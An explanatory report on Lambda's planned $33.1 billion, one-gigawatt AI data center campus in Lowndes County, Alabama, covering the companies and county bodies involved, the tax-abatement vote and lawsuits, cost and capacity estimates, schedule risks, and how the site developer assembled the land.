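# Lambda's planned gigawatt AI data center in Lowndes County, Alabama

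## What Lambda announced and who is involved

Project Red Clay is a planned data center campus in Lowndes County, Alabama, about six miles southwest of Montgomery, the state capital. The county has about ten thousand people. The campus would be a group of buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Lambda, a San Francisco company that rents out computing for artificial intelligence, announced on November 4, 2026 that it would build and run the campus. Lambda estimates the investment at $33.1 billion. The campus would draw about one gigawatt of electricity, as much as several hundred thousand homes.

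Construction had not begun by early December 2026. The county commission had voted 3–2 in October to approve a tax agreement. Two lawsuits sought to overturn that approval, and one of the three commissioners who voted for it had left office.

### The announcement

Gallagher (2026) reported in *Lambda announces $33.1 billion AI data center in Lowndes County* that Lambda expects construction to start in the first quarter of 2027 and take up to five years. The company predicts more than 1,000 construction jobs and more than 225 permanent jobs in operations, technical and support work. The site is near the junction of U.S. Highway 80 and Alabama Highway 21, by the unincorporated community of Burkville. Lambda also promised neighbors and other electricity customers that it would cool the computers with liquid in a closed loop, limit noise and light, pay for the grid equipment the campus needs,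 and help fund a $10 million community program.

These are Lambda's own estimates, and the company said it would refine the design, timing and expected impacts as planning went on. Some of the numbers differ between accounts. Blevins (2026), in *Project Red Clay awards $500,000 to help Lowndes County homeowners*, gave a construction period of three to six years and at least 225 permanent local jobs when the campus opens, rising to more than 300 once it is complete. Gallagher had given 225 as the number of jobs at full scale.

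Coverage before November gave a much smaller price, but it was not an estimate of the same thing. *‘I Know I Couldn’t Live Here’* (Bethune and Baratta, 2026) described a $1.5 billion facility. In a statement reported in *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development* (Barrett, 2026), the developers put the cost at $1.5 billion or more "in the development stage". They had not yet named a company to run the campus.

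The data center's planned capacity is 1 GW, with room to grow to 1.5 GW, and the first buildings should be running in the last quarter of 2028, according to ServerNews' *Lambda построит гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД в Алабаме* (2026), a Russian article that draws on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Alabama reporters mostly use the larger number, 1,500 megawatts, because the site's developer requested that much capacity from the local utility.

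### Gigawatts and IT power

A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), or a billion watts. It measures how fast something uses electricity. The total amount used is that rate multiplied by time, so a campus that drew a full gigawatt around the clock would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours in a year.

Barrett equates 1,500 MW with roughly one million homes, in a state of about two million households. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group on the opponents' side of the dispute, estimates around 900,000 homes in *Lowndes County, Alabama Residents Call for Accountability and Transparency* (August 2026). NRDC adds that 1,500 MW is more than 11 percent of the utility's current generating capacity. Scaled down to one gigawatt, these figures come to between 600,000 and 670,000 homes and between 7 and 8 percent of the utility's capacity.

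Not all of that electricity would reach a computer. Some of it runs pumps, fans and chillers, and some turns to heat in transformers and backup batteries on the way. What does reach the computers is the IT power. Engineers express the relation between the two as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt went into computing. A campus that draws 1 GW in total has about 910 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.1, and 800 MW at a PUE of 1.25. The total matters to the utility and its other customers, while IT power matters to firms that want to rent chips because it determines how many chips can run. Comparing one site's total with another site's IT power can easily introduce an error of a tenth or a fifth.

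ServerNews does not specify which of the two its 1 GW figure refers to. The 1,500 MW request must be for total power, because a utility supplies the whole site, including cooling. ServerNews presents 1.5 GW as an expansion of the same 1 GW, so both figures are probably totals.

### Lambda

Lambda is an AI cloud company. It buys large numbers of AI chips, installs them in data centers and rents out the computing power, so its customers do not have to buy chips or construct buildings themselves. The trade press calls such companies "neoclouds" to distinguish them from the older, broader cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers use the chips to create AI models (training) and to run finished models that answer users (inference).

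Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012. In May 2026 the company changed its leadership, citing the scale of what it planned to build. Michel Combes, who had earlier run the phone company Sprint and the network equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, became chief executive. John Donovan, a former head of AT&T's communications business, became chairman. Stephen Balaban became chief technology officer, and Michael Balaban became chief product officer. Combes and Donovan are both telecom executives used to raising and spending billions on physical networks. Lambda named "capital formation" among Combes's main tasks. Its November 2025 funding round raised a little over $1.5 billion, roughly a twentieth of the Alabama campus's expected cost.

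Lambda says it uses 15 data centers across the United States, ServerNews reported, and its customers include Microsoft and Anthropic. It plans to go public. In September 2026 it announced plans for a data center in Oklahoma, and it has also announced one in Kansas City, Missouri. Lambda aims to manage 3 GW of AI computing by 2030. Red Clay would provide 1 GW, a third of that, but if construction takes the full five years, part of the campus will be finished after the target date.

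### The other parties

**Cloverleaf Infrastructure** is the site developer. It assembles land, power and permits, then sells the prepared site to an operator, in this case Lambda. Founded in 2024, the company has offices in Houston and Seattle and is led by chief executive David Berry. County or court papers may instead use the name Sandstone Cliffs DevCo, a company Cloverleaf owns and set up for the project's early phases. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a minority investment in Cloverleaf, which is why some headlines call the campus "Nvidia-backed". Cloverleaf declined to name an operator through the spring and summer because it had not yet reached an agreement with one. It still had not named one when the county voted in October, as Everett (2026) noted in *Lowndes County Commission approves 20-year tax abatement for Nvidia-backed data center*.

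**Alabama Power**, the state's largest electric utility, would supply the electricity. It needs regulatory approval to do so.

**The Lowndes County Commission**, the county's five-member governing body, could not simply forbid a data center on private land because Lowndes, like most Alabama counties, has no planning or zoning authority. It could vote on a tax abatement, which gives up part of a tax for a fixed number of years, and a development agreement, a contract that sets conditions on how the campus is built and run. Chairman Charlie King Jr. and commissioners Fletcher Hayes and Robert Harris voted for both, while Dickson Farrior and Joseph Barganier voted against. Harris has since lost his seat to Clifford "Cee" Jackson, who opposes the project's location.

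**The Lowndes County Economic Development Commission** is an unelected body whose task is to attract business. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the elected commission. It recommended the project to that commission and supplied projections of what the county would earn. Its chairman, Thomas Ellis, told a public hearing in April that he had served on it as a volunteer for 15 years, Black Belt News Network reported.

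**Protect Lowndes County** is a group of residents who organized against the project. About 350 people signed its August petition, which asked the commission to release its records, name the companies involved and disclose the expected water and energy use. In November the group and the Alabama Rivers Alliance, an environmental organization, sued the commission, Walter (2026) reported in *Lowndes County Commission sued over data center tax break*. Lawyers from NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent both groups. Protect Lowndes County member Adrian Johnson, a district judge whose land borders the site, has spoken against the project as a resident.

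Nearly every number in the public debate over the campus comes from one of these parties. Lambda, Cloverleaf and the economic development commission, which all want the campus built, supplied the job and revenue figures. Some of the figures on its burdens come from groups suing over it.

### Lowndes County

Johnson said in an interview for Yellowhammer News' *An 800-acre data center is being quietly pushed in Lowndes County* that the county has about ten thousand people, and he guessed that four or five hundred live within two or three miles of the site. Lambda's $33.1 billion would come to more than $3 million per county resident.

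More than 70 percent of Lowndes County's residents are Black and around a quarter live below the federal poverty line, according to census figures in Inside Climate News' *On the Historic Route From Selma to Montgomery, an AI Cloud Looms*. The county is in the Black Belt, a band of the South named for its dark soil. In parts of Lowndes, that soil drains too poorly for ordinary septic systems to work, and many households have no safe way to dispose of sewage. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, toured the region in 2017 and described homes surrounded by pools of sewage. The Biden administration reached a settlement with Alabama to address the problem, but President Trump ended that effort in 2025.

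The 1965 voting rights march from Selma to Montgomery followed Highway 80, which runs past the site. The marchers spent one night on a farm about a mile from the planned campus, and some opponents consider the land historic for that reason.

The county is also short of employers. A plastics plant in Burkville is due to close in February 2027, Everett (2026) reported in *Lowndes County Commission tables support for Project Red Clay*. Cloverleaf held an open house for residents in the cafeteria of a middle school that had closed because the local population was shrinking, so the promise of tax money for schools matters here. Some residents still distrust it. Perman Hardy, a county native who went to the open house, considers the promises of tax revenue and jobs empty, Inside Climate News reported.

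### Timeline and present status

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | A local newspaper, *The Lowndes Signal*, breaks the story. Farrior moves to refuse any tax abatement in advance, and the motion fails. | Yellowhammer News |
| April 28 | Residents testify against the project for hours before the commission. | Black Belt News Network |
| May 19 | Harris loses the Democratic primary to Jackson. | Everett |
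| August 24 | Protect Lowndes County presents its petition to the commission. | Barrett |
| October 9 | Cloverleaf's request for a tax abatement reaches the commission. | Everett |
| October 13 | The commission approves the abatement and the development agreement, 3–2. | Everett |
| Later in October | A first group of residents sues the commission. | Walter |
| November 3 | Protect Lowndes County and the Alabama Rivers Alliance file the second suit. | Walter |
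| November 4 | Lambda announces that it will build and operate the campus. | Gallagher |
| November 23 | The project announces a $500,000 grant for household septic systems. | Blevins |
| Week of November 23 | With Jackson now seated, the commission votes 3–2 to table a resolution of support for the project, and 3–2 to stop funding the economic development commission. | Everett |

The new majority has not changed the October agreements. Everett reported that the commission took no vote on the abatement or the development agreement in late November, so both remained in place while plaintiffs in the two lawsuits asked a Lowndes County judge to overturn their approval. Lambda then planned to start construction in one to four months. The commission's next regular meeting was set for December 14.

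## What the campus would contain, what it would cost and how long it would take

Lambda plans to break ground within months but has not finished designing the campus. The most detailed public plan predates Lambda's involvement. Company documents obtained by Inside Climate News show four main buildings of 720,000 square feet each on around 800 acres, along with a warehouse of 100,000 square feet and an office of 30,000. ServerNews reported the same layout in November for a 1 GW campus with room for 1.5 GW.

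Lambda may still change the plan. Danielle Decatur, Cloverleaf's vice president of community engagement, told Inside Climate News that a data center's eventual operator often determines many of its specifications. Gallagher reported that Lambda will use sight-line modeling to decide where to put the buildings.

Each of the four main buildings would have as much floor space as a dozen football fields. The campus's total floor space would be about 69 acres, less than a tenth of the 800-acre site. Much of the remaining land would hold substations, generators, cooling equipment and roads, with open ground between them and the neighbors.

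### What fills the buildings

AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the computing. They perform a huge number of simple calculations at once. Technicians mount the chips on trays with ordinary processors and memory, then stack the trays in a rack, a steel cabinet taller than a person. A B300-generation Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws well over 100 kilowatts, as much as several dozen homes. A one-gigawatt campus would have five or six thousand of these racks.

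Optical fiber connects the racks in a network, and copper cables connect the chips inside each rack. When a company trains a large model, it splits one calculation over thousands of chips, and each chip repeatedly has to wait for results from the others, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

High-voltage lines bring in the electricity, and transformers in substations lower the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any part that develops a fault. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start. A large diesel generator supplies two or three megawatts, so backing up a full gigawatt would take several hundred. An operator can install fewer if its customers mainly train models, because a training run can stop and resume from its last saved state, while a model that is answering users has to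 keep running. The plan evidently includes some backup generators, because Cloverleaf told Everett that the development agreement sets standards for running them.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. At this density, air can't carry the heat away fast enough, so pumps push liquid past the chips and on to chillers, refrigeration machines that usually stand outdoors. Lambda plans to circulate the same liquid in a closed loop.

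### How the cost divides

Most of the money goes on the computers. As a rough planning figure, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling cost $10 million to $15 million for each megawatt of IT power. A complete AI data center costs far more than that. A useful comparison stands in nearby Montgomery: a data center that belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook. Epoch AI's *Meta Montgomery*, an entry in that research group's directory of large data centers, puts its capital cost at $5.8 billion for 153 MW of IT power:

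$5.8 billion ÷ 153 MW = about $38 million per MW

If $10 million to $15 million of that pays for the buildings, power and cooling, the other $23 million to $28 million, or between 60 and 75 percent of the total, pays for chips, racks and network.

The announced price of the same campus can differ by a factor of three or four, depending on whether it covers only the buildings or also includes the chips.

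### Testing the $33.1 billion

At Epoch AI's rate for Montgomery, $33.1 billion would pay for:

$33.1 billion ÷ $38 million per MW = about 870 MW of IT power

A new liquid-cooled site probably has a PUE, the ratio of total power to IT power, between 1.1 and 1.25. With 870 MW of IT power, the campus would draw roughly 960 to 1,090 MW in total, so Lambda's price is consistent with a one-gigawatt campus.

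It doesn't fit 1.5 GW, because the PUE would have to be about 1.7 to leave only 870 MW for computing, which would be very wasteful for a new site. The table instead calculates the cost from the size of the campus. It also gives the computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip released in 2022) that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 153 MW supports 175,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,140 per MW.

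| Total draw | PUE | IT power | Cost at the Montgomery rate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.1 | 909 MW | $34.5 billion | 1.04 million |
| 1 GW | 1.25 | 800 MW | $30.3 billion | 0.92 million |
| 1.5 GW | 1.1 | 1,364 MW | $51.7 billion | 1.56 million |
| 1.5 GW | 1.25 | 1,200 MW | $45.5 billion | 1.37 million |

The announced $33.1 billion falls between the two one-gigawatt rows. It would pay for about a million H100-equivalents, nearly six times what Epoch AI estimates Meta had running in Montgomery in July 2026. Lambda would need another $12 billion to $19 billion to fill 1.5 GW. The 1.5 GW figure is therefore best read as the electricity Cloverleaf asked for and might one day use, which is more than the campus Lambda has priced would need.

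The campus would hold fewer than a million actual chips, since each new chip does the work of more than two H100s. Lambda expected to fit more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs into its 24 MW data center in Kansas City, Missouri, or a little over 400 per MW. At that density, the Alabama campus would hold around 400,000 GPUs.

The floor area of Red Clay's four main buildings also suggests a one-gigawatt design. Spreading 870 MW over them gives about 300 watts per square foot, which is close to the density projected for Meta's Montgomery campus. Meta's announced expansion would bring that campus to roughly 1.3 million square feet, and Epoch AI projects 358 MW of IT power there in early 2027. That is about 275 watts per square foot, if the announced area covers all six buildings in the projection. A 1.5 GW campus in Red Clay's four buildings would need 420 to 470 watts per square foot. Lambda might manage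 that without a fifth building, because racks are getting denser.

The figure of $38 million per MW is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, based on satellite images, a model of how much heat the visible cooling equipment can remove, and assumptions about which chips are inside. Epoch AI's projected cost for early 2027, $13.6 billion for 358 MW, also comes to $38 million per MW, but it does not independently confirm the estimate because the same method produced both numbers. Meta also buys far more chips than Lambda does and may get better prices. If the estimate is off by a fifth in either direction, $33.1 billion would buy between about 730 and 1,090 MW of IT power. The high end would require a total draw of 1.2 to 1.4 GW, which is still less than 1.5 GW.

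Lambda's $33.1 billion figure must include the chips. It is two and a half to four times the $9 billion to $13 billion that buildings, power and cooling for 870 MW would cost.

### What newer chips would change

Epoch AI's estimate for Montgomery assumes Nvidia B300 chips. Lambda doesn't expect to open its first building until late 2028, and by then it will probably be buying a later generation. That would change both the megawatt and H100-equivalent figures above.

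Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If the chips of 2028 do twice as much per watt as the B300 and cost the same per megawatt, $33.1 billion would still equip 870 MW, but the campus would have about two million H100-equivalents instead of one million.

The price per megawatt will probably rise, though. Customers care more about computing power than watts, so Nvidia can charge more per megawatt for better chips. If the full cost rose by a quarter, to about $47 million per MW, the same budget would equip only about 700 MW. The campus would still have around 1.6 million H100-equivalents but would draw only 770 to 870 MW in total. Lambda would then have to find more money or leave part of the campus empty.

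Lambda would build in stages over up to five years, so the last building would probably hold different chips from the first. The H100-equivalent also becomes a less reliable measure as chips differ more from the H100. Epoch AI's figures count 8-bit arithmetic and leave out 4-bit arithmetic, which has produced much of the recent gain in speed.

The $33.1 billion figure therefore depends on a forecast of what chips will cost between 2028 and 2032. Chips are the most expensive part of the project, and Lambda can't know their future price, though it can estimate the cost of the concrete and steel fairly well today.

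### Three investment figures

The project has had three price tags: $1.5 billion, $16 billion and $33.1 billion. All three can be true at once.

The first and smallest cost figure came from Cloverleaf, whose May 27 update described the project as a minimum $1.5 billion investment (Everett, 2026, *‘Our history has always been priced cheap’*). In their August statement, the developers applied the same minimum to the development stage, a qualifier that some reporters dropped. At the Montgomery rate, $1.5 billion would equip about 40 MW, less than a twentieth of the campus. The sum is believable for a site developer's work of buying and grading land, building roads and paying for the first electrical work. It could also be a safe minimum from a company that didn't yet know who would buy the site or what the buyer would put there.

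The $16 billion figure appears in documents Cloverleaf published. According to ServerNews, Cloverleaf has committed to making "commercially reasonable" efforts to invest at least that much in total capital spending no later than seven years after the facility opens. Of the three figures, this is the closest to a promise, but it is weak in several ways.

One is the phrase "commercially reasonable", which in a contract generally means that a company has to try as hard as a sensible business would in its position. The company doesn't have to succeed, and it can take its own costs into account. If customers for AI computing disappeared in 2029, the builder could stop at $8 billion and argue that continuing would have made no business sense. The county would then have to prove in court that the builder hadn't tried hard enough, which is much harder than showing that it missed a fixed spending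 target by the deadline.

The deadline isn't fixed either, because the seven years start when the facility opens, so there is no deadline if nothing opens. If "opens" refers to the first building, and that building opens in late 2028, the seven years end in late 2035. If it refers to the completed campus, they could end in 2039.

The $16 billion minimum is a little under half of $33.1 billion, or about the cost of completing two of the four buildings. But "total capital spending" could include replacement chips, and operators often replace chips after about five years. One finished building would cost around $8 billion, including $5 billion to $6 billion for computing equipment. Replacing that equipment once would bring total spending to $13 billion or $14 billion, so a campus a quarter of the planned size could come close to the minimum.

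The wording also leaves open whether the promise binds Lambda. David Berry, Cloverleaf's chief executive, said the October deal "really locks in two things": how the project will be built and what the county and state will gain. In the same article, Everett reported Cloverleaf's statement that the binding standards for setbacks, noise, water use, lighting and generators carry over to the operator, but that list didn't include the amount of investment. Decatur had gone further in the spring, telling Inside Climate News that anything the company says in public would be enforceable through contracts with the operator or agreements with local governments. But a contract between Cloverleaf and Lambda might not let the county sue. The county is safest if the promise is in its own development agreement, in a clause that names later owners of the campus. Even that protection depends on two pending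 lawsuits, because the plaintiffs want to throw out the single vote in which the commission approved both the development agreement and the tax abatement.

The largest figure, $33.1 billion, is a nonbinding estimate. Gallagher's report describes it as an investment in Alabama and doesn't break it down. It roughly matches the cost calculated above for a complete one-gigawatt campus with its first set of chips. The estimate may also include the grid equipment Lambda has said it will pay for.

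Announced prices elsewhere are just as hard to compare. OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW campus near Savannah, Georgia, which county leaders valued at $20 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The Georgia campus would use over three times as much electricity as Lambda's, yet it is valued at $13 billion less. Its value works out to about $6 million per MW, a sixth of the Montgomery rate. That is too little for a campus full of chips, so the county probably left out most of the computing equipment.

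### The schedule

If Lambda starts in the first quarter of 2027 and takes the full five years, it will finish by early 2032. The first buildings, due in the last quarter of 2028, would open 18 to 24 months after the start.

Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at Meta's site in the same area began operating in June 2026, a little over 27 months after the start of land clearing, which it dates to March 2024. A satellite image showed both buildings under construction by July 2025, with all their chillers in place. In March 2026 they were nearly complete, but equipment still lay around the site and there were few cars in the parking lot. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and for commissioning, the testing of each system before it takes a full load.

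If Lambda worked at Meta's pace, its first building would open between April and July 2029. To meet its late 2028 date, Lambda would have to be three to nine months faster than Meta, which is much richer and has built many data centers. Meta's first two buildings together have 153 MW of IT power, while one of the four Red Clay buildings would have about 220 MW. Lambda could still meet its date by switching on part of one building, because "first capacity" can be a small amount.

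The five-year limit looks easier to meet. Later buildings go up faster once a site has roads, a substation and experienced crews. Epoch AI projects that Meta will add 205 MW in Montgomery in the eight months to February 2027, about 25 MW a month. If Lambda opened one full building in late 2028, it would have a little over three years to finish the other three and would need to add about 17 MW a month.

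Part of Meta's projected speed comes from simpler structures. For two of the added buildings, Epoch AI bases its date on the tents Meta has put up at Prometheus, its much larger campus in Ohio. Those tents took about 12 months from the start of the structure to operation. Cloverleaf's plan for Red Clay shows large buildings, which take longer. Lambda could switch to lighter structures if it fell behind.

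The schedules for other campuses of a gigawatt or more extend further. OpenAI expects to receive power for its Georgia campus in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). The developer Kanza Park Place told the local station KVOE that it hopes to start a gigawatt-scale campus in Emporia, Kansas, by the second quarter of 2029 and that full construction could take ten years.

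| Site | Size | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Montgomery, first two buildings | 153 MW of IT power | 27 months from land clearing to operation | Satellite record, Epoch AI |
| Meta Montgomery, six buildings | 358 MW of IT power | 36 months from land clearing to operation | Projection, Epoch AI |
| Red Clay, first capacity | Not specified | 18 to 24 months from the start of construction | Plan, ServerNews |
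| Red Clay, whole campus | 1 GW | Up to 60 months from the start of construction | Plan, Gallagher |
| OpenAI, Georgia | 3.2 GW | Power in phases, 2028 to 2032 | Plan, Axios |
| Emporia, Kansas | About 1 GW | Up to 10 years | Plan, KVOE |

Only the first row describes finished work, and that site has less than a fifth of the IT power that Lambda's budget would buy. Large projects also tend to fall further behind schedule than small ones, because more suppliers have to deliver on time and one late part can delay a whole building.

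### Equipment that could arrive late

Large transformers often cause delays. Few factories make them, usually to order for a particular substation, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. If Lambda ordered them in early 2027, they could arrive after the first building is supposed to be running in late 2028. To open on time, Lambda probably needs transformers that it, Cloverleaf or Alabama Power has already ordered. Buyers have also faced long waits for high-voltage circuit breakers, switchgear and large backup generators, for similar reasons. The builders of other AI campuses are trying to buy the same equipment.

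The chips are installed last and have their own shortages. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which only a few companies make, and a specialized packaging step to join the memory to the processor. When either runs short, Nvidia has to decide which customers wait. Late chips delay construction less than a late transformer does, because crews can finish and test the building without them. They are worse for Lambda's income, since Lambda can't rent out computing from an empty building.

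Skilled labor could also run short. Electricians do much of the work inside a data center, and Lambda's project in Burkville could compete for them with Meta's in Montgomery. But the timing may help Lambda. Epoch AI projects that Meta will finish its six buildings in February 2027, just as Lambda hopes to start, though Lambda would need most of its electricians later.

Alabama Power still needs regulatory approval to supply the campus, so Lambda could finish a building on schedule but have no power to run it.

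Satellite images would show Lambda's progress long before an official opening. In Montgomery, all the chillers were visible more than 11 months before Epoch AI judged the first buildings to be operating. At that pace, a full building at Red Clay would need its chillers in place by about January 2028 to open in the last quarter of that year. If the site is still bare ground by then, the first date has almost certainly slipped.

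## How the land was assembled and an operator found

Cloverleaf was assembling land for the campus before most neighbors heard of the project in April 2026. It sought power and tax terms while still looking for an operator, so residents argued about the campus for half a year without knowing who would run it. Because Cloverleaf had spent much of the year preparing the site, Lambda could plan to break ground within months of announcing the campus in November.

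### How a site developer works

A company that wants a gigawatt of computing can take years to find land near a strong enough power line, get a utility to commit and satisfy local officials. A site developer does that work in advance, at its own risk, and charges for the time it saves the company.

Data center developers start by looking for large, cheap tracts close to existing high-voltage transmission lines, because a new line can take longer to permit and build than a data center. One such line crosses the Lowndes site. Adrian Johnson, a district judge who lives beside the site, told Yellowhammer News that Cloverleaf chose it because of its access to power.

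The developer then needs control of the land, but it doesn't have to buy it yet. It can pay the owner a small sum for an option, which is the right to buy at a fixed price before a fixed date. For example, a two-year option on 800 acres at $5,000 an acre, bought for 5 percent of the price, would put $200,000 at risk instead of $4 million. If the utility can't supply the site, the developer lets the option lapse and looks elsewhere.

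While the developer controls the land, it asks the utility for power and works on permits and local agreements. Tract (2025), another site developer, announced that it had bought 1,515 acres in Caldwell County, Texas, after 18 months of work with state agencies, local communities and utilities. By the time Tract closed the purchase, the site had its land-use approvals and a target date for its first utility power, and Tract knew it was buying a site for more than 2 GW of data centers.

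Lowndes County has no zoning, so Cloverleaf did not have to request rezoning, which is often how neighbors learn about a project. The company did need rezoning in Monroe County, Georgia, where officials changed 525 acres from agricultural and conservation use to commercial use in November 2024, according to New Project Media's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure proposes 300-acre expansion of 1.12 GW data center campus*. An advocate for residents told News From The States that Lowndes County's lack of zoning is part of why Cloverleaf could buy the land and start developing it. The first binding decision the Lowndes County commission had to make in public was about taxes.

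The last step is the sale, which can be very profitable. ServerNews reported in November that TC Austin Acquisitions had bought about 620 acres in Iowa and resold the land the same day, at a steep markup, for a Microsoft data center. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) found that Amazon's data center division paid the developer of an industrial park in Lamar County, Georgia, $270 million for its land. Amazon said only that it was evaluating the property as a data center site.

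Cloverleaf seems to value this stage at $1 million per megawatt. New Project Media put the Georgia project at $1.12 billion for 1.12 GW, and Cloverleaf described the Lowndes project as a minimum of $1.5 billion when it was asking for 1,500 MW. The identical rate suggests that the $1.5 billion was a rule of thumb and not a budget for this site.

### Why the buyer stays unnamed

Sometimes the developer doesn't have a buyer yet, as Cloverleaf didn't in June. "You can't really talk about something if it's not real yet," Cloverleaf's Danielle Decatur told Inside Climate News.

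A buyer that does exist usually has reasons to keep quiet too. Landowners ask for more money when they know a rich company needs their parcel. If the plans are public, competitors can work out where the company is expanding and how fast. A company comparing several sites also doesn't want to announce them all and then disappoint the communities it doesn't choose. Buyers therefore often ask developers and local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Land prices could have mattered in Lowndes, since Johnson said Cloverleaf also wanted a neighboring 700-acre tract, though he didn't think the owner wanted to sell.

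Until the operator is named, the public can't look up how it has treated its neighbors elsewhere. The promises are also harder to rely on. Johnson asked in April whether there would be "privity" between Cloverleaf and the eventual owner. Privity is the legal relationship between the parties to a contract, and without it a person usually can't enforce the contract's terms.

Careful drafting can fix much of that. *Community Questions* (2026), which answers questions about a data center proposed in Pottawatomie County, Kansas, advises the county to make every commitment enforceable against successors, operators, affiliates and future owners.

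But a county can't judge from a well-drafted contract whether an unnamed company has enough money. In October, Johnson told a public meeting that "one of the wealthiest corporations in the world" was asking Lowndes for a tax break, Everett reported. That was natural to assume, because the best-known buyers of such sites are companies like Meta and Google. The operator turned out to be Lambda, which is far smaller and will have to raise nearly all of the $33.1 billion from others. Whether it can raise the money may be the most important question about the project, and residents had no chance to ask it before the commission voted.

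Lambda's announcement came 22 days after that vote and one day after the county election. Companies rarely settle a deal of this size in three weeks, so Cloverleaf was probably already talking to Lambda when the commission voted. Commissioner Dickson Farrior had tried to prevent this situation by proposing that the county grant an abatement only to the eventual owner-operator, but his resolution failed in July, according to *Mystery data center could receive 30-year tax break* (Blevins, 2026).

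Secrecy can also put a deal at risk. Opponents of an OpenAI data center in Effingham County, Georgia, have asked a judge to void its land deal, which officials handled under the name Project Camellia. They allege that the county's development authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*. Open-meetings laws apply to public bodies, so the same argument in Lowndes could only challenge what the county's own bodies did and would not apply directly to private land purchases.

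### Cloverleaf and its investors

Cloverleaf started with more than $300 million from two private equity firms, NGP and Sandbrook Capital. Private equity funds have to return money to their investors within a limited number of years, and a site developer earns most of its money when it sells a site, so Cloverleaf has a strong reason to find buyers quickly.

Cloverleaf also can't develop many large sites with its own money. The $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion minimum for Lowndes, and the company has other projects to pay for. Most of the spending at this stage would have to come from lenders, new investors or the buyer.

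Nvidia, one of the new investors, took a minority stake in August. It can sell more chips when its customers have sites with enough power to run them. It had also invested in Lambda in 2025, so it owns part of both the company that prepared the site and the company that plans to run it. It will probably sell the chips that go inside, too. Nvidia might have helped the two companies find each other, though that is only a guess.

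Cloverleaf held an open house in Hayneville, the county seat, in June. Ann Burgwin Faulkner, who had helped organize the opposition, told a Cloverleaf representative that residents should have heard about the project from the company first, and that they opposed it more firmly as they learned more. Decatur said she understood the frustration and offered commitments on things Cloverleaf could control, such as the type of cooling.

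Some opponents stayed outside, including Chequita Surles-Johnson, who sat in a camping chair behind a police barrier in the parking lot. She farms 100 acres with her husband and serves the produce at their diner near the site. Inside Climate News reported that she wanted the developers to know residents were watching. She fears higher utility bills and pollution from the backup generators, and she doesn't believe a data center will bring families to the county.

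### The agreement with Lambda

According to Gallagher's account of the November announcement, Cloverleaf "readied the site for development" and Lambda will build on it. The account doesn't give a sale price or specify whether Lambda has bought the land, leased it or agreed to buy it later.

Cloverleaf still seems to be involved. ServerNews described it in November as the company preparing the site for construction. It and Lambda are jointly paying for the community program. Everett reported that the resolution of support the commission tabled in late November named Cloverleaf as developer and Lambda as operator, and would have set up regular communication with both companies.

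These facts fit a conditional sale, in which the buyer pays a deposit first and the rest once agreed conditions are met. Lambda would have good reason to want such terms while the power supply and tax agreement are unsettled, because it can't run a gigawatt data center on the site without enough electricity. If the sale is conditional, Lambda could withdraw and lose only its deposit. Cloverleaf would then keep the site and could offer it to another company, so the project could continue without Lambda.

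A completed sale should normally appear in the county's land records. In Alabama, the probate judge's office records deeds, and anyone can look them up. The equivalent office in Lamar County confirmed Amazon's purchase to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

A sale might not appear in the records if Lambda buys the company that holds the land, because the name on the deed would stay the same. Site developers often put each project in its own company, and Cloverleaf has Sandstone Cliffs DevCo for Lowndes and Rum Creek DevCo for Georgia. If Sandstone Cliffs holds the land, Lambda might prefer to buy the company, because any permits and contracts in the company's name would usually stay with it. Lambda's planned stock market listing offers another way to find out, since its prospectus would have to describe its major commitments, and a $33.1 billion campus would surely count as one.

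### How large the site is

Most accounts and the company's plans put the site at about 800 acres. Blevins wrote in July that Cloverleaf had assembled "more than 800 acres". By October, Everett was describing a site of more than 1,000 acres.

Cloverleaf may have added land between July and October. It probably didn't get the whole 700-acre tract that Johnson mentioned, because the total would then be about 1,500 acres, and "more than 1,000" would be an odd way to describe that. A few smaller parcels would explain the difference better. The campus plan may also cover only 800 acres, with Cloverleaf controlling more land around it.

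The acreage of the Georgia project varies for the same kind of reason. Officials rezoned 525 acres of a 948-acre site, and Cloverleaf later proposed adding 300 acres, for a total of more than 1,200. It wanted the extra land to spread out the buildings and reduce damage to wetlands, New Project Media reported. More land in Lowndes could likewise put more distance between the buildings and the neighbors, but it could also leave space for the expansion to 1.5 GW, which many neighbors would welcome much less.

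### What Cloverleaf does when residents object

Dozens of residents came to the June open house in shirts printed with a quote from Cloverleaf. The words came from a September 2025 email that Michael Evans, a development principal at the company, sent to local officials in Michigan about another proposed data center. "Cloverleaf will not work in communities where this type of development is unwelcome," he wrote, or where it "does not match the existing use of the land". He said the company would make that decision "10 times out of 10". Evans attended the open house and referred questions about the shirts to Cloverleaf's public relations team, Inside Climate News reported.

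The quotation gave opponents an obvious strategy. Rev. Tom Gardner, who lives along the site's boundary, visited seven churches within two miles and asked their pastors to send people to the open house. "Let's make sure they know that they are not wanted in Lowndes County," he said in a video that Blevins quoted.

Cloverleaf stayed. It could argue that "unwelcome" means unwelcome to a community's officials, and in Lowndes the economic development commission had recommended the project and three of the five county commissioners later voted for it. That argument has been harder to defend since November, when the new majority declined to reaffirm the county's support.

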